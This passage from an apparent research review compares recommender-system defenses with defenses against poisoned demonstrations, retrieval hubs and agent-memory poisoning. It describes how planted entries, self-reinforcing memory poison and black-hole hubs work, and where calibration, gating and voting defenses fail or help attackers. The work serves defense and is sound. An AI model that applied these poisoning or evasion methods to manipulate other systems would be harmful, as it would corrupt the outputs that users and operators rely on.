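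Torres and colleagues argue that this attack would fail against a memory with simple deduplication, which removes repeated entries, but they didn't test this. In a related setting, *Glue pizza and eat rocks* (2024) reports that filtering out duplicate or similar texts made an attack on document retrieval less successful. But a filter that removes only exact copies might miss poisoned entries with different surrounding sentences, and a stricter one could discard legitimate memories of similar tasks.

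Yu and colleagues found the same crowding without an attacker. When they added altered versions of training examples to a demonstration pool, most of the retrieved examples were variants of the same few originals, which lowered accuracy and robustness. They fixed this by allowing at most one version of each example, original or altered, in a prompt.

Limiting the number of copies does little against an attacker who needs only one. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a memory with 8,000 legitimate entries. When a request contained the trigger, the retriever they used almost always ranked a single planted entry first, and with two planted entries it always ranked one of them first. AgentPoison and MINJA needed more entries to do as well.

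The number of honest entries in the prompt also matters. With five planted entries, most of the attacks that Wang, Yang and colleagues compared worked best when the agent retrieved about five memories. They worked less well when it retrieved more, because the extra memories were all honest. The researchers' own attack succeeded every time at every setting, so retrieving more honest memories doesn't protect against every planted one.

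MPBench's repeated claims benefit from copies in a different way, because an agent that summarizes its history may take repetition as a sign of importance and save the claim, even if only once. The repeated claim had the highest storage rate of any attack on Hermes, at 85.2%, though Dash and colleagues don't report a version without the repetition. Deduplicating the store afterwards wouldn't help, since the repetition has its effect before the claim is stored.

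### When an agent learns from its own poisoned actions

A recommender's choices shape the clicks it learns from next. An agent that saves completed tasks as examples could enter a similar loop. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe how a poisoned memory leads to a bad action, the agent records the action as a success, and the record misleads it again later. Dash and colleagues point to a version of this loop in agents that keep revising their skills, where any step that runs without an error may count as validated. Their benchmark doesn't measure how a skill changes over repeated use.

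A simple model shows when such a loop would grow. Suppose an agent picks k past examples at random for each task and saves every finished task as a new example. A share p of the store is poisoned, and a prompt with at least one poisoned example produces another poisoned example with probability a. The next entry is then poisoned with probability

a · (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)

For small p, this is about akp, so the poisoned share grows if ak is greater than 1 and shrinks if ak is less than 1. With eight examples per prompt (k = 8), the poisoned share shrinks toward zero if a is 0.1 but grows to about 14% if a is 0.2. Growth is more likely if the retriever favors poisoned entries, and less likely if the agent recognizes bad outcomes and doesn't save them.

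*MemoryDojo* has the best measurements of this kind of spread. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguished the original poisoned entries from ones that appeared later, when the agent wrote new memories or the memory system changed old ones. With unoptimized instructions, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved some of it from these later entries, depending on the memory system. With optimized instructions, the range was 37% to 63%. The researchers left retrieved memories out of the record they saved after each task, so this spread didn't come from copying the old prompt back into memory. An agent that saves its whole prompt might spread poison faster.

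But in the longer series of up to 60 mixed tasks, the share of affected tasks fell over time for four of the five memory systems and stayed at about 15% for Letta. Poisoned entries apparently didn't accumulate as fast as the clean entries they competed with, except perhaps in Letta, which keeps a core memory available in every session.

An attacker can also plant text that causes the agent to store it repeatedly. In *Zombie Agents*, the planted text instructs the agent to return to the poisoned page, so the agent stores the text again on each visit. In agents that keep only their recent history, this text stayed in memory throughout more than 20 rounds, while new text pushed out ordinary injections. However, this loop depends on the agent following an instruction rather than learning from apparent success.

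Condensing experience before saving it may slow both kinds of loop. In *Zombie Agents*, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time when agents saved their raw history, about 12% when they saved written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when they saved refined lessons.

*MemoryDojo* shows that poison can spread through an agent's own writing, but it doesn't show how much harm the spread adds. The optimized instructions spread more and changed behavior more often, but better wording could explain both. Researchers could isolate the effect of the spread by running the same tasks with the agent's later writes blocked. They would also need to plant false examples instead of instructions to learn whether imitation alone can sustain the spread.

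## Defenses that correct biased scores

A system can keep popular items and hubs in its collection and correct their scores. It estimates how well each item scores regardless of the query, then removes that part of the score. Calibration methods for language models do something similar with labels instead of items. Researchers designed most of these corrections for accidental skew. An attacker who can influence the estimate, or keep a planted entry from showing up in it, may escape the correction or even gain from it.

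### LogQ correction

A two-tower model learns to score the item a user chose above items the user didn't choose, called negatives. Comparing the chosen item with the whole catalog takes too much computation, so developers often use items chosen by other users in the same training batch as negatives. Popular items then appear as negatives more often than rare ones, and each appearance lowers their scores.

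LogQ correction subtracts log Q from an item's score during training, where Q is the item's probability of appearing in a batch. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, give the standard loss as

loss = −log [ exp(sₚ) / (exp(sₚ − log Qₚ) + Σ exp(sᵢ − log Qᵢ)) ]

Here sₚ is the score of the chosen item, and the sum covers the sampled negatives. Since exp(s − log Q) equals exp(s)/Q, the correction multiplies the term for a negative with a 1% chance of appearing by 100, and the term for one with a 0.01% chance by 10,000. Over many batches, a popular item's extra appearances and smaller weight cancel out.

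Their revision fixes an inconsistency in this formula. The chosen item is always present, so chance plays no part in its selection, yet the standard loss treats it like a sampled item. The revised loss removes it from the denominator and gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right:

loss = −(1 − P) · log [ exp(sₚ) / Σ exp(sᵢ − log Q′ᵢ) ]

P is the model's current probability for the chosen item, and Q′ is the sampling probability with that item excluded.

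Without a correction, the top 1,000 results on a music streaming service with over 300 billion recorded interactions included 31% of what users listened to the next day. The standard correction raised this to 43%, and the revised one to 46%. In the top ten, the standard correction did slightly better. On two public datasets, the revised correction beat the standard one in 11 of 16 comparisons, so the gain is less consistent than Khrylchenko and colleagues suggest.

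LogQ correction doesn't reduce popularity bias, and can increase it. Suppose 10% of all users watch film A and 0.1% watch film B, while 20% of horror fans watch A and 2% watch B. With uncorrected negatives, a model that fits the data perfectly ranks films for horror fans by how much more popular they are with that group than with everyone. The ratio is 2 for A and 20 for B, so B comes first. With the correction, the model ranks films by the percentage of horror fans who watch them, so A comes first. This ranking better predicts what people will watch, but according to earlier work cited by Kim and colleagues, frequently sampling popular items as negatives eases popularity bias.

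For the same reason, the correction may help a shiller. Fake interactions with an item also make it appear more often as a negative for honest users, and the correction removes that penalty. Khrylchenko and colleagues didn't test the correction against an attacker.

A developer who trains a demonstration retriever with in-batch negatives could use the correction unchanged. When the language model reads a prompt, its weights are fixed and there are no negatives to sample. A developer could still copy the formula by subtracting the log of each label's count from that label's attention scores, but this wouldn't serve the same purpose. Q is a by-product of how developers build batches, whereas the label counts in a prompt may reflect how common each label really is, or what an attacker planted.

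### Normalizing vectors when ranking

To reduce the advantage of long vectors, Kim and colleagues leave training alone and rank items by

score = cos(u, v) · ‖v‖^(1 − p)

where u is the user's vector, v is the item's vector and p sets the strength of the correction. With p = 0 this gives the same ranking as the dot product, and with p = 1 it is the cosine. An item of length 3 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 1.8 at p = 0, about 1.04 at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 1. An item of length 1 that points exactly toward the user always scores 1, so half strength isn't quite enough to put it first.

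With full normalization, the share of relevant items in the top 20 rose from 7.5% to 14.2% on the Gowalla dataset of location check-ins, from 0.9% to 4.9% on Yelp, and from 1.1% to 6.5% on MovieLens. These gains are large, but every item in the test data was equally likely to be the right answer, which favors methods that recommend rare items. Real users choose popular items more often, and Atamaniuk's experiments showed that vector length can carry useful information about them.

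Both the formula and the goal transfer to the selection stage. A demonstration retriever can rank by cosine similarity, and many already do. This removes any advantage a planted text gets from having a long vector, but not the advantage it gets from a central position. The black-hole attack, for example, worked well under cosine ranking.

Normalizing queries and keys at the reading stage, as Qwen3-4B does, doesn't stop an attacker from adding copies or finding text whose key points in a favorable direction. Kim and colleagues tested only accidental bias, so their results don't show how much the method would hinder an attacker who plans for it.

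### Hubness normalization

Querybank normalization looks for hubs by comparing each item with a stored set of typical queries, the query bank. The corrected score is

exp(β · s) / Σ exp(β · s_b)

where s is the item's similarity to the new query, s_b is its similarity to query b in the bank, and β is a positive constant. In logarithms, the method subtracts a measure of the item's general attractiveness from its score. Here is a made-up example with three queries in the bank and β = 10:

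| Item | Similarity to new query | Similarity to each bank query | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right photo | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Universal hub | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Concept-specific hub | 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.2 |

The universal hub matches every query in the bank, so it falls to last place. The concept-specific hub looks like an ordinary item because none of the bank's queries concern its subject, so it stays first.

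Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the method on their planted images. Universal hubs ranked first for 85.1% of captions before the correction and for none after it. Hubs aimed at a cluster of related captions still ranked first for 95.3% of their targets, down from 100%, and hubs aimed at a word ranked first for 22.9%, down from 28.6%. They explain that the correction is less effective against targeted hubs because the target queries differ too much from the typical queries in the bank.

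The correction also made the cluster-based hubs harder to notice, because they now ranked first for only 0.1% of unrelated captions instead of 8.6%. The hubs remained almost as effective on the target queries.

These hubs weren't designed to get around the defense. Zhang and colleagues left testing an attacker who knows about it to future work, though they expect such an attacker to do better. They also point out that the system has to update its records whenever someone adds an item, because a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. A variant of the defense that runs more than 100 times faster let universal hubs into the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

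Li, Zhou and colleagues tried four other hubness corrections against the black-hole attack, which places vectors at the centers of many clusters. The table gives the range over three text collections, and its last column shows how much of the original top ten each method preserved.

| Correction | Top-ten places taken by the attack | Original results preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5–93.7% | 100% |
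| Z-score: give every dimension the same mean and spread | 65.4–83.1% | 85.8–89.7% |
| Centering: subtract the average vector, then scale to length 1 | 1.7–12.3% | 58.7–76.7% |
| noHub: recompute the vectors to spread them more evenly | 0.7–47.3% | 5.5–11.4% |
| TCPR: remove the part of the query that points toward the center of its neighbors | 0.1% | 1.3–1.6% |

TCPR stops the attack but also replaces almost all of the legitimate results. Centering is the only reasonable compromise, and it still changes about a quarter to two fifths of the results. This may overstate the harm, because the last column measures agreement with the old ranking, and some of the new results may be just as relevant. However, Li, Zhou and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who knows about the correction and recomputes the cluster centers after it.

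Hubness normalization can be applied to demonstration selection with the same formula and goal, since a demonstration pool is also a collection of vectors. Updating the records takes much less computation for a few thousand demonstrations than for millions of documents. But universal hubs are probably a smaller threat to such a pool than concept-specific hubs, which querybank normalization barely affects.

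### Contextual calibration

At the reading stage, a demonstration's key depends on the rest of the prompt, so a system can't store its similarity to a bank of queries in advance. It can instead run the finished prompt on a test input and see which label the model prefers. Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration does this by replacing the user's input with a content-free one, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find all the labels equally likely, but GPT-3, given one positive and one negative demonstration, assigned "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

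The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input:

corrected score of label y = P(y | input) / P(y | content-free input)

If the model then gives a review 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", the corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "negative". Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three content-free inputs and reported accuracy gains of up to 30 percentage points for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

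In logarithms, contextual calibration also subtracts the advantage that a label has regardless of the query. Its formula is therefore close to that of hubness normalization, but with labels instead of items and a bank of one to three empty queries. The two methods have similar goals, but contextual calibration corrects the combined effect of all the demonstrations and can't single out a planted one.

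### Newer calibration methods

A model's answer to "N/A" may be a poor measure of its bias on real inputs, because "N/A" is an odd thing to classify. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) instead averages each label's log-probability over a batch of real inputs and subtracts that average. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) takes the average over a fixed set of about 100 questions, with an equal number for each right answer. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with two examples in the prompt. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

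| Task | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions (bAbI) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Four-choice social science questions | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points in all four subject areas of the four-choice test and made the model's answers less evenly spread across the four choices. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points. The other two methods changed four-choice accuracy by less than a point.

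Guo and Yuan report a similar ranking for models that give nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 such cases. Batch calibration restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the input once the shared bias was removed, and eight of them were not repaired by any correction of this kind.

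Batch calibration needs a batch of inputs that represents normal use, and an attacker may be able to send some of those inputs. Suppose positive reviews have log-odds of +2 in favor of "positive" and negative reviews have −2. In a balanced batch, the average is zero. If an attacker sends enough negative reviews to make up 90% of the batch, the average falls to −1.6. The correction subtracts this average, which adds 1.6 to every score, so a mildly negative review with log-odds between −1.6 and 0 is classified as positive. RBCorr's fixed set avoids this problem, but its corrections rarely transfer well between prompt formats. When Bhatt and Ivanova tested this, a transferred correction kept at least 80% of its benefits in only 10.4% of cases.

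That is a serious limitation if a retriever picks new demonstrations for every query, since each prompt then has its own bias. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, designed a method for this case. As the model reads each demonstration, the method records how improbable its label seemed given the earlier ones. A small network, trained on labeled examples, turns these surprises into a correction for each label. With three retrieved demonstrations, the table shows average accuracy over eight datasets:

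| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Contextual calibration, repeated for each query | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Batch calibration, one correction for all queries | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Surprise calibration | 78.7% | 81.0% |

Surprise calibration may be the most promising of these methods against planted labels, because a wrong label usually surprises the model. Tan and colleagues found that more surprising labels shifted the model's preferences further, and the network learns to reverse this shift. But they trained and tested the method on ordinary demonstrations. An attacker who knew of the method could look for wrong labels that seem plausible in context.

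All of these methods also need a known list of possible answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this rules out open-ended text, which is what most agents produce. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends calibration to labels of several tokens, but still needs a fixed set of labels.

### Calibration and attacks on a single subject

If hubness normalization is a good guide, calibration should reduce attacks that push every input toward one label and largely miss attacks that affect one subject. Suppose a planted demonstration adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive" for complaints about one hotel chain and leaves other reviews unchanged. Calibrating on the input "N/A" misses this shift because "N/A" doesn't mention the chain. If 2% of a batch are complaints about that chain, the batch average rises by 0.04, so batch calibration removes only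 0.04 of the 2.

None of these calibration papers tests that prediction, or tests the correction against an attacker who knows about it. Work on attacks hasn't run either test. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) tried defenses against poisoned demonstrations that included filtering out improbable words, translating into German and back, and adding clean examples or corrective instructions, but none of these calibrates the labels. *ICLShield* (2025) still described its method as the first defense against backdoor attacks on in-context learning, in which poisoned demonstrations make the model respond to a hidden trigger.

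### Reweighting attention inside the model

Yu and Ananiadou correct the attention heads instead of the final probabilities. Their method for majority label bias takes the rarer label's contribution in each of the heads they identified, multiplies it by

a = 0.03 × (larger label count / smaller label count)

and adds the result to the model's final vector. With four demonstrations of one label and three of the other, a is 0.04. With four and one, it is 0.12. For recency bias, they remove the positional term from the same heads and recompute their outputs.

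On average, these corrections reduced majority label bias by 22% and recency bias by 17% in prompts with only honest demonstrations. A defender would need access to the model's internals and would have to find the right heads for each model, and perhaps for each kind of label.

The first correction has a similar goal to recommender methods that give rare items more weight, but it uses a new formula, which boosts a rare label by a ratio of counts instead of subtracting a logarithm. The second correction has the same goal as methods that remove position bias from clicks, but it also uses a different formula. Yu and Ananiadou didn't test either correction against an attacker. Removing the positional term should weaken an attacker who relies on placing a demonstration last. Boosting the rarer label is riskier, because the attacker may have planted that label.

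### A correction that helps the attacker

Suppose a prompt contains four honest demonstrations with the same label, each with an attention score of 1.5. An attacker plants one demonstration with a different label and a score of 2. The planted label's share of the weight is

e² / (e² + 4e^1.5) = 7.39 / 25.32 = 29%

The honest label wins through numbers, although each honest demonstration scores lower than the planted one. Now a defender who worries about majority label bias subtracts the log of each label's count from its scores. The honest scores fall by log 4 and the planted score by log 1, which is zero. The four honest demonstrations together now count only as much as one did before:

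e² / (e² + e^1.5) = 7.39 / 11.87 = 62%

The correction has treated the honest majority as a bias and removed it. Adding honest demonstrations no longer helps. With ten honest demonstrations, the planted share would be 14% without the correction, but it is still 62% with it.

Contextual calibration can have the same effect. If the model spreads its attention evenly over the five demonstrations when the input is "N/A", and its label probabilities match those weights, the honest label gets 80% and the planted one 20%. Calibration divides each label's score by these figures, which multiplies the planted label's odds by four, as the log correction does. Yu and Ananiadou's method makes a much smaller correction in the same direction.

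The correction helps the defender against an attacker who relies on copies. If four planted demonstrations score 1.5 each and the one honest demonstration scores 2, the planted share falls from 71% to 38%. But if the four demonstrations are honest and the one is planted, the honest share falls by the same amount, and the defender can't tell from the label counts alone which case applies.

A weaker correction limits the damage in both cases. Subtracting only half the log of the count gives the single planted demonstration 45% of the weight, short of a majority, and the four planted copies 55%, still a majority. To protect against both attacks, the defender needs information that the scores don't contain, such as who contributed each demonstration.

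## Defenses that screen entries or limit their influence

Correcting scores leaves a planted entry in the collection. A defender can instead try to find and remove it, or assume that some planted entries will get through and limit how much damage each can do. Recommender research offers methods for both. Screening works best when there are many entries to compare, and the strictest limits work only if the system can consider entries separately.

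### Comparing fake profiles with real ones

Shilling detectors use statistics about all users to find profiles that real people are unlikely to have. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed an early measure in 2005. It takes the gap between each of a user's ratings and the item's average, and gives more weight to items with few ratings:

deviation of user u = (1/n) Σ |rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵢ| / Nᵢ

Here n is the number of items the user rated, r̄ᵢ is an item's average rating and Nᵢ is its number of ratings. A rating three stars above the average adds 0.3 to the sum if the item has 10 ratings, but only 0.003 if it has 1,000. The measure therefore picks out users who rate obscure items far above the average, as many shillers do.

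Other detectors compare profiles with each other, because 100 fake profiles made from one recipe tend to be more alike than the profiles of 100 real people. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns of agreement in the ratings, such as a shared taste for horror films. Real users follow these patterns to some degree, but profiles with randomly chosen filler items hardly do, so the detector flags the users who contribute least to the patterns. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang showed in 2009 that attackers can evade this check by choosing their filler from the popular items that real users tend to rate.

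A prompt with eight demonstrations is too small for such comparisons. If the honest pool is half positive and half negative, eight random examples split 4–4 only 27% of the time, so a 5–3 split caused by one flipped label looks normal.

A large pool gives the defender more entries to compare. For example, a program could compare each entry's label with the labels of the 50 most similar entries and flag any entry that disagrees with 48 of them. This would catch a lone false label, but it would also flag sarcastic reviews and other hard examples with correct labels, which may be especially useful as demonstrations. It would miss planted entries that outnumber the genuine ones around them. Like most screening of a pool, it protects only the selection stage, so an attacker who can write directly into the prompt bypasses it.

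### Scanning a collection for hubs

The scanner in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* runs thousands of sample queries against a collection and counts how often each item appears in the results, giving more weight to higher positions. It compares each count with the median, using a measure of spread that a few extreme items can't distort. It also measures how many different subjects are covered by the queries that retrieve each item. An operator then inspects the highest-scoring items, up to a fixed share of the collection called the alert budget.

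The main tests added ten universal hubs to a collection of about 5,000 images. An inspection budget of 0.2% allowed the operator to check ten items, and nine of them were hubs. Doubling the budget to twenty items caught all ten hubs, along with ten harmless images.

The scanner works best when hubs are rare. Its basic count separated planted from normal items perfectly when planted items made up no more than 2% of the collection. At 10%, a planted item outscored a normal one only 76% of the time in a collection of computer code, but still did so every time in a collection of captioned photos. The researchers consider attacks of 10% or more unlikely and easy to notice in other ways. That view is reasonable for a collection of a million documents, but in a pool of 500 demonstrations an attacker would need only about 50 entries to reach 10%.

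The researchers also scanned a million web passages without planting anything. With a review budget of 0.1%, an operator would have to check 1,000 harmless passages. These all scored below 10, whereas planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. A fixed cutoff could therefore spare the operator most of this review. However, the hubs' scores came from much smaller collections, and the gap might be narrower if hubs were planted among the million passages. The tested attacks also didn't try to evade the scanner, and the researchers leave attacks that do to future work.

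### Checking entries before storing them

A hub can do harm between its arrival and the next scan. *When Global Gating Is Enough* proposes an admission gate that checks each document before the system stores it. The gate keeps a set of test queries and records each query's similarity to its tenth-closest document. A new document with a higher similarity would enter that query's top ten. If it would enter too many top tens, the gate holds it for review.

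The main test used 100,000 documents and 5,571 test queries, so the average document appeared in the top ten for about 0.56 queries. The researchers chose a cutoff that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed, which was roughly four top-ten appearances.

| Type of document | Share held back |
|---|---|
| Planted hubs, placed directly in embedding space | 100% |
| Planted hubs made of actual words (average of five runs) | 91% |
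| Natural hubs (the 1% that queries retrieve most often) | 86% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Random documents | 1.2% |

Despite the 86%, reviewers would see only about 1,200 of every 100,000 documents, because natural hubs are just 1% of the collection. If the random sample contains its fair share of hubs, they account for about 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points. Most of the documents under review would then be the ones that searches return most often, so a careless reviewer could do a lot of harm by rejecting them.

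The gate adds about 3% to the time needed to store a document. Its test against adaptive attackers was fairly demanding, because they could reduce a hub's reach outside its target topic to avoid detection. The gate caught 92.5% of hubs that were still retrieved for about a quarter of the topic's queries, but only 36% of those retrieved for 7%. The paper doesn't count the weaker hubs as effective, though one query in 14 might well be enough for an attacker who cares about a single topic. The paper also leaves out attacks that spread the work over many weak entries. The black-hole attack partly does this, since each of its vectors serves one small cluster.

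### Whether to check each topic separately

The two papers differ on whether a defender should also look for hubs within each topic. The scanner paper tested ten topic-specific hubs planted alongside 15 harmless universal ones. A scan of the whole collection ranked none of the ten in its top ten, while a scan limited to queries on the target topic found them all. The gate paper found that a topic-level check caught no additional hubs with any of five encoders. For hubs made of actual words, the topic-level check caught 85%, compared with 91% for the global check.

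The results conflict less than they seem to. The scanner missed the topic-specific hubs because harmless hubs filled its short list. On average, a topic-specific hub outscored 99.5% of the other items, so only about 25 of the 5,000 ranked above it. A list of 50 would probably have caught most of the topic-specific hubs. The gate holds back every item above its cutoff, however many there are.

The gate paper attributes its result to the shape of the embedding space. The average query on a topic points in a similar direction to the average query overall, with cosines of 0.47 to 0.96 depending on the encoder, so moving a document toward one topic also moves it toward queries in general. Consistent with this, the planted hubs in the main setting reached the top ten for 59% of queries on their topic but also for 6.6% of all queries. They therefore appeared in about 370 top-ten lists, far above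 the cutoff of four.

If this were the whole explanation, topic checks would help more with encoders whose topics are less aligned. They didn't help with any encoder, and the global gate did worst with the most aligned one, catching only 58% of topic-specific hubs. The very low cutoff may matter as much as the geometry. The documents about Covid were an exception. They were distinct from the rest of the collection and had only 50 queries, and a topic-specific hub there could escape both checks.

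A pool of demonstrations for many unrelated tasks may contain several isolated groups like this. The defender at least knows what the tasks are, so scanning each task's demonstrations separately seems worthwhile, though neither paper tested this.

### Filtering out odd words

Filters can also protect the reading stage by cleaning demonstrations already in the prompt. One filter, Onion, leaves out each word of a text in turn and uses a small language model to measure how predictable the rest is. It then deletes the words whose absence makes the text much more predictable.

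Zhou and colleagues tested Onion against their own attack, which adds a few words to every demonstration so that the model calls negative reviews positive. Onion recovered 73–78% of the accuracy lost on negative reviews for Vicuna-7b, 3–37% for two other models and none for LLaMA3.1-8b. The attackers didn't have to adapt to the filter, because the added words barely changed how predictable the prompts were. This kind of filter also can't detect a false label on a normal sentence.

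### Making influence depend on a track record

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter, published in 2007, doesn't try to identify fake users. Each rater starts with a tiny reputation R, and the recommender adds raters one at a time:

new prediction = (1 − β) × prediction without the rater + β × prediction with the rater

Here β is R or 1, whichever is smaller. When the user later reveals whether they liked the item, the rater's reputation changes by

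β × (error without the rater − error with the rater)

Suppose the system predicts an 80% chance that someone will like a film, and a fake rater would lower this to zero without a limit on its influence. With a reputation of 0.1, the fake rater lowers it only to 72%. If the person likes the film, the squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.078, so the damage is 0.038. The rater's reputation falls by 0.1 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.096, to 0.004, so it can barely affect the next prediction.

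For squared error and similar measures, the damage a rater does is never more than the reputation they lose, and reputation can't fall below zero. A rater's total damage, minus any help they gave, therefore can't exceed their starting reputation. If each new account starts with 0.0001, a thousand fake accounts can do at most 0.1 of damage in total, whatever strategy they use. The drawback is that the system also makes little use of honest newcomers until they have built up a reputation.

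The guarantee has a weakness similar to that of Yan and Van Roy's bound, because it treats all errors alike. An attacker can earn a reputation on a hundred unimportant films and then use it to manipulate recommendations of the film they are targeting.

A similar limiter for demonstrations would have to combine predictions made with and without each entry, then learn the right answer afterwards. Someone who asks a model a single question rarely supplies that answer. The method suits agents better, since they can often tell whether a task succeeded.

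### Reading each demonstration separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, limits each document's influence without any feedback. The model answers from each document separately, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer based on it. The system then combines the answers, for example by counting the keywords they share.

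With demonstrations, the model could label the query once for each example and take a vote. Suppose eight demonstrations give six votes for "negative" and two for "positive". An attacker who replaces one can change the result to 5–3 at worst, and "negative" still wins. Replacing two can make it 4–4. In general, a lead of d votes survives m replacements if

d > 2m

This is a certificate, a proof that no attack of a given size can change this answer. Clever wording doesn't help the attacker, because the calculation already assumes that every planted demonstration causes the most damage possible. Under softmax, one crafted demonstration could in principle take 90% of a head's attention, but in this vote it never gets more than an eighth. The attacker therefore needs many demonstrations, as a shiller needs many fake profiles.

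The certificate protects the reading stage, but it depends on which entries the retriever selects. If planted entries fill most of the prompt, as happened with search results in the black-hole attack, they win the vote. ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 successor, looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict each other and favors those with higher rank or reliability. But rank is a poor guide when an attacker has designed an entry to rank highly.

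The method runs the model eight times instead of once, but the loss of context may be the bigger drawback. A single hotel review labeled "bar" doesn't show that "foo" is an option. Even with one demonstration of each class, Qwen3-4B usually failed to retrieve the right nonsense label in Gao and Gao's tests. Some examples, such as "put -> put", are also ambiguous on their own. If the model repeats the only label in its prompt, the vote becomes a count of the retrieved labels, and the language model contributes nothing. Meaningful labels and clear instructions should reduce this problem.

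As a compromise, a system could divide 24 demonstrations into six groups of four, so that each group shows both labels. One altered demonstration then affects only one group. But six groups can guarantee an answer against at most two altered demonstrations, while 24 separate votes could guarantee it against 11. The system also shouldn't form groups by rank, because a planted entry near the top would push every entry below it down a place and could change several groups.

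### Adding clean demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues propose adding a few trusted demonstrations to the prompt, a simpler defense at the reading stage. The table shows accuracy on negative film reviews from SST-2 when the attack has altered four demonstrations.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean examples first | Clean examples last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% |
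| Vicuna-7b | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% |
| LLaMA-13b | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% |

Across this and a second set of reviews, clean examples recovered 40–86% of the lost accuracy when they came first and 0–63% when they came last. Even when the clean examples came first, LLaMA3.1-8b misclassified more than half of the negative SST-2 reviews.

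Given recency bias, clean examples should work better at the end, close to the query, and for harmful requests they did. With four altered demonstrations, Mistral-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 98.9% of requests. Clean examples at the start lowered this to 93.6%, and clean examples at the end lowered it to 8.6%. For LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct, the rate was 62.0% without the defense, 66.4% with clean examples first and 9.3% with them last. A defender therefore can't rely on one placement for every task.

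The defense makes the prompt longer and requires examples that the defender trusts. A defender with enough trusted examples could leave out the doubtful ones, so the method is most useful when the doubtful examples contain something the trusted ones lack. The attackers in these tests chose their words without the trusted examples in the prompt. Attackers who chose their words with those examples in place might recover some of the attack's strength.

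### Preparing for altered text

DARD, from Yu and colleagues, adds deliberately garbled copies of training examples to the demonstration pool. When a user's input contains misspellings or odd synonyms, the retriever can then find similarly garbled examples with correct labels. This defense works through how demonstrations are selected, but it protects against altered queries, not planted demonstrations.

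They tested DARD on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three attacks on the query removed an average of 74.1% of the model's accuracy without a defense and 58.5% with DARD. But the first figure is for the word-matching retriever BM25 and the second for the embedding model SBERT. Comparing each retriever with itself gives a different picture:

| Retriever | No defense | DARD |
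|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% |

With SBERT, DARD therefore helped about twice as much as the headline comparison suggests. Retraining the model on garbled examples did about as well as DARD with SBERT, at 60.5%, and gave higher accuracy on normal inputs.

DARD needs no retraining, but the researchers had to run attacks beforehand to make 16,206 garbled examples. They garbled only examples that the test inputs would retrieve, whereas a real system would have to handle inputs that aren't known in advance. They also used the same three attacks to make the examples and to test the defense, so the results don't show how well DARD handles a new kind of attack.

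Adversarial training changes the model itself. Anwar and colleagues tried it on their small transformers, which learn a linear rule from 40 numerical examples. During training, they repeatedly attacked the current version of the model and taught it to give the right answer anyway. Models trained against attacks that altered three examples could also resist attacks that altered seven. Giving an ordinarily trained model 100,000 steps of adversarial training worked about as well as training a model adversarially from the start for 500,000 steps.

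Training against altered vectors hardly reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against false labels reduced it moderately. Protection against one kind of attack carried over only partly to the other. The test attacks used the model's gradients, which made this a stronger test than most defenses in this section have faced. But the researchers urge caution about anything more complex than linear rules. Adversarial training also has no close counterpart in retrieval, because it changes how the model learns from examples, not the examples themselves.

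### Sources and duplicates

Provenance, the record of where an entry came from, supplies information that similarity scores lack, but it is a crude filter by itself. *When Global Gating Is Enough* points out that a rule rejecting every untrusted source wrongly rejects no more than 1% of honest documents only if 99% of honest sources are already on the trusted list.

Provenance could help more as a second check on documents the gate has flagged. Suppose the defender trusts 90% of honest sources. Rejecting every document from an untrusted source would lose 10% of honest documents. If the gate flags 1.2% of documents regardless of source, rejecting only those that are both flagged and untrusted would lose about 0.12%. The paper recommends combining the two checks but didn't build or test the combination.

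Provenance could also support a vote certificate, which is useful only if the defender can limit how many retrieved demonstrations are planted. If a system accepts at most one demonstration per contributor in each prompt, an attacker with one account controls at most one vote. An attacker can still get around this limit by using many fake accounts, as in shilling attacks on recommender systems.

Removing duplicates limits copies at the selection stage and takes little computation. The scanner in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* looks for identical texts and for vectors that are very close together. However, it gives less weight to large groups of duplicates because they are often harmless template text. An attacker might exploit this by planting enough copies to look like a template.

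### Screening what agents remember

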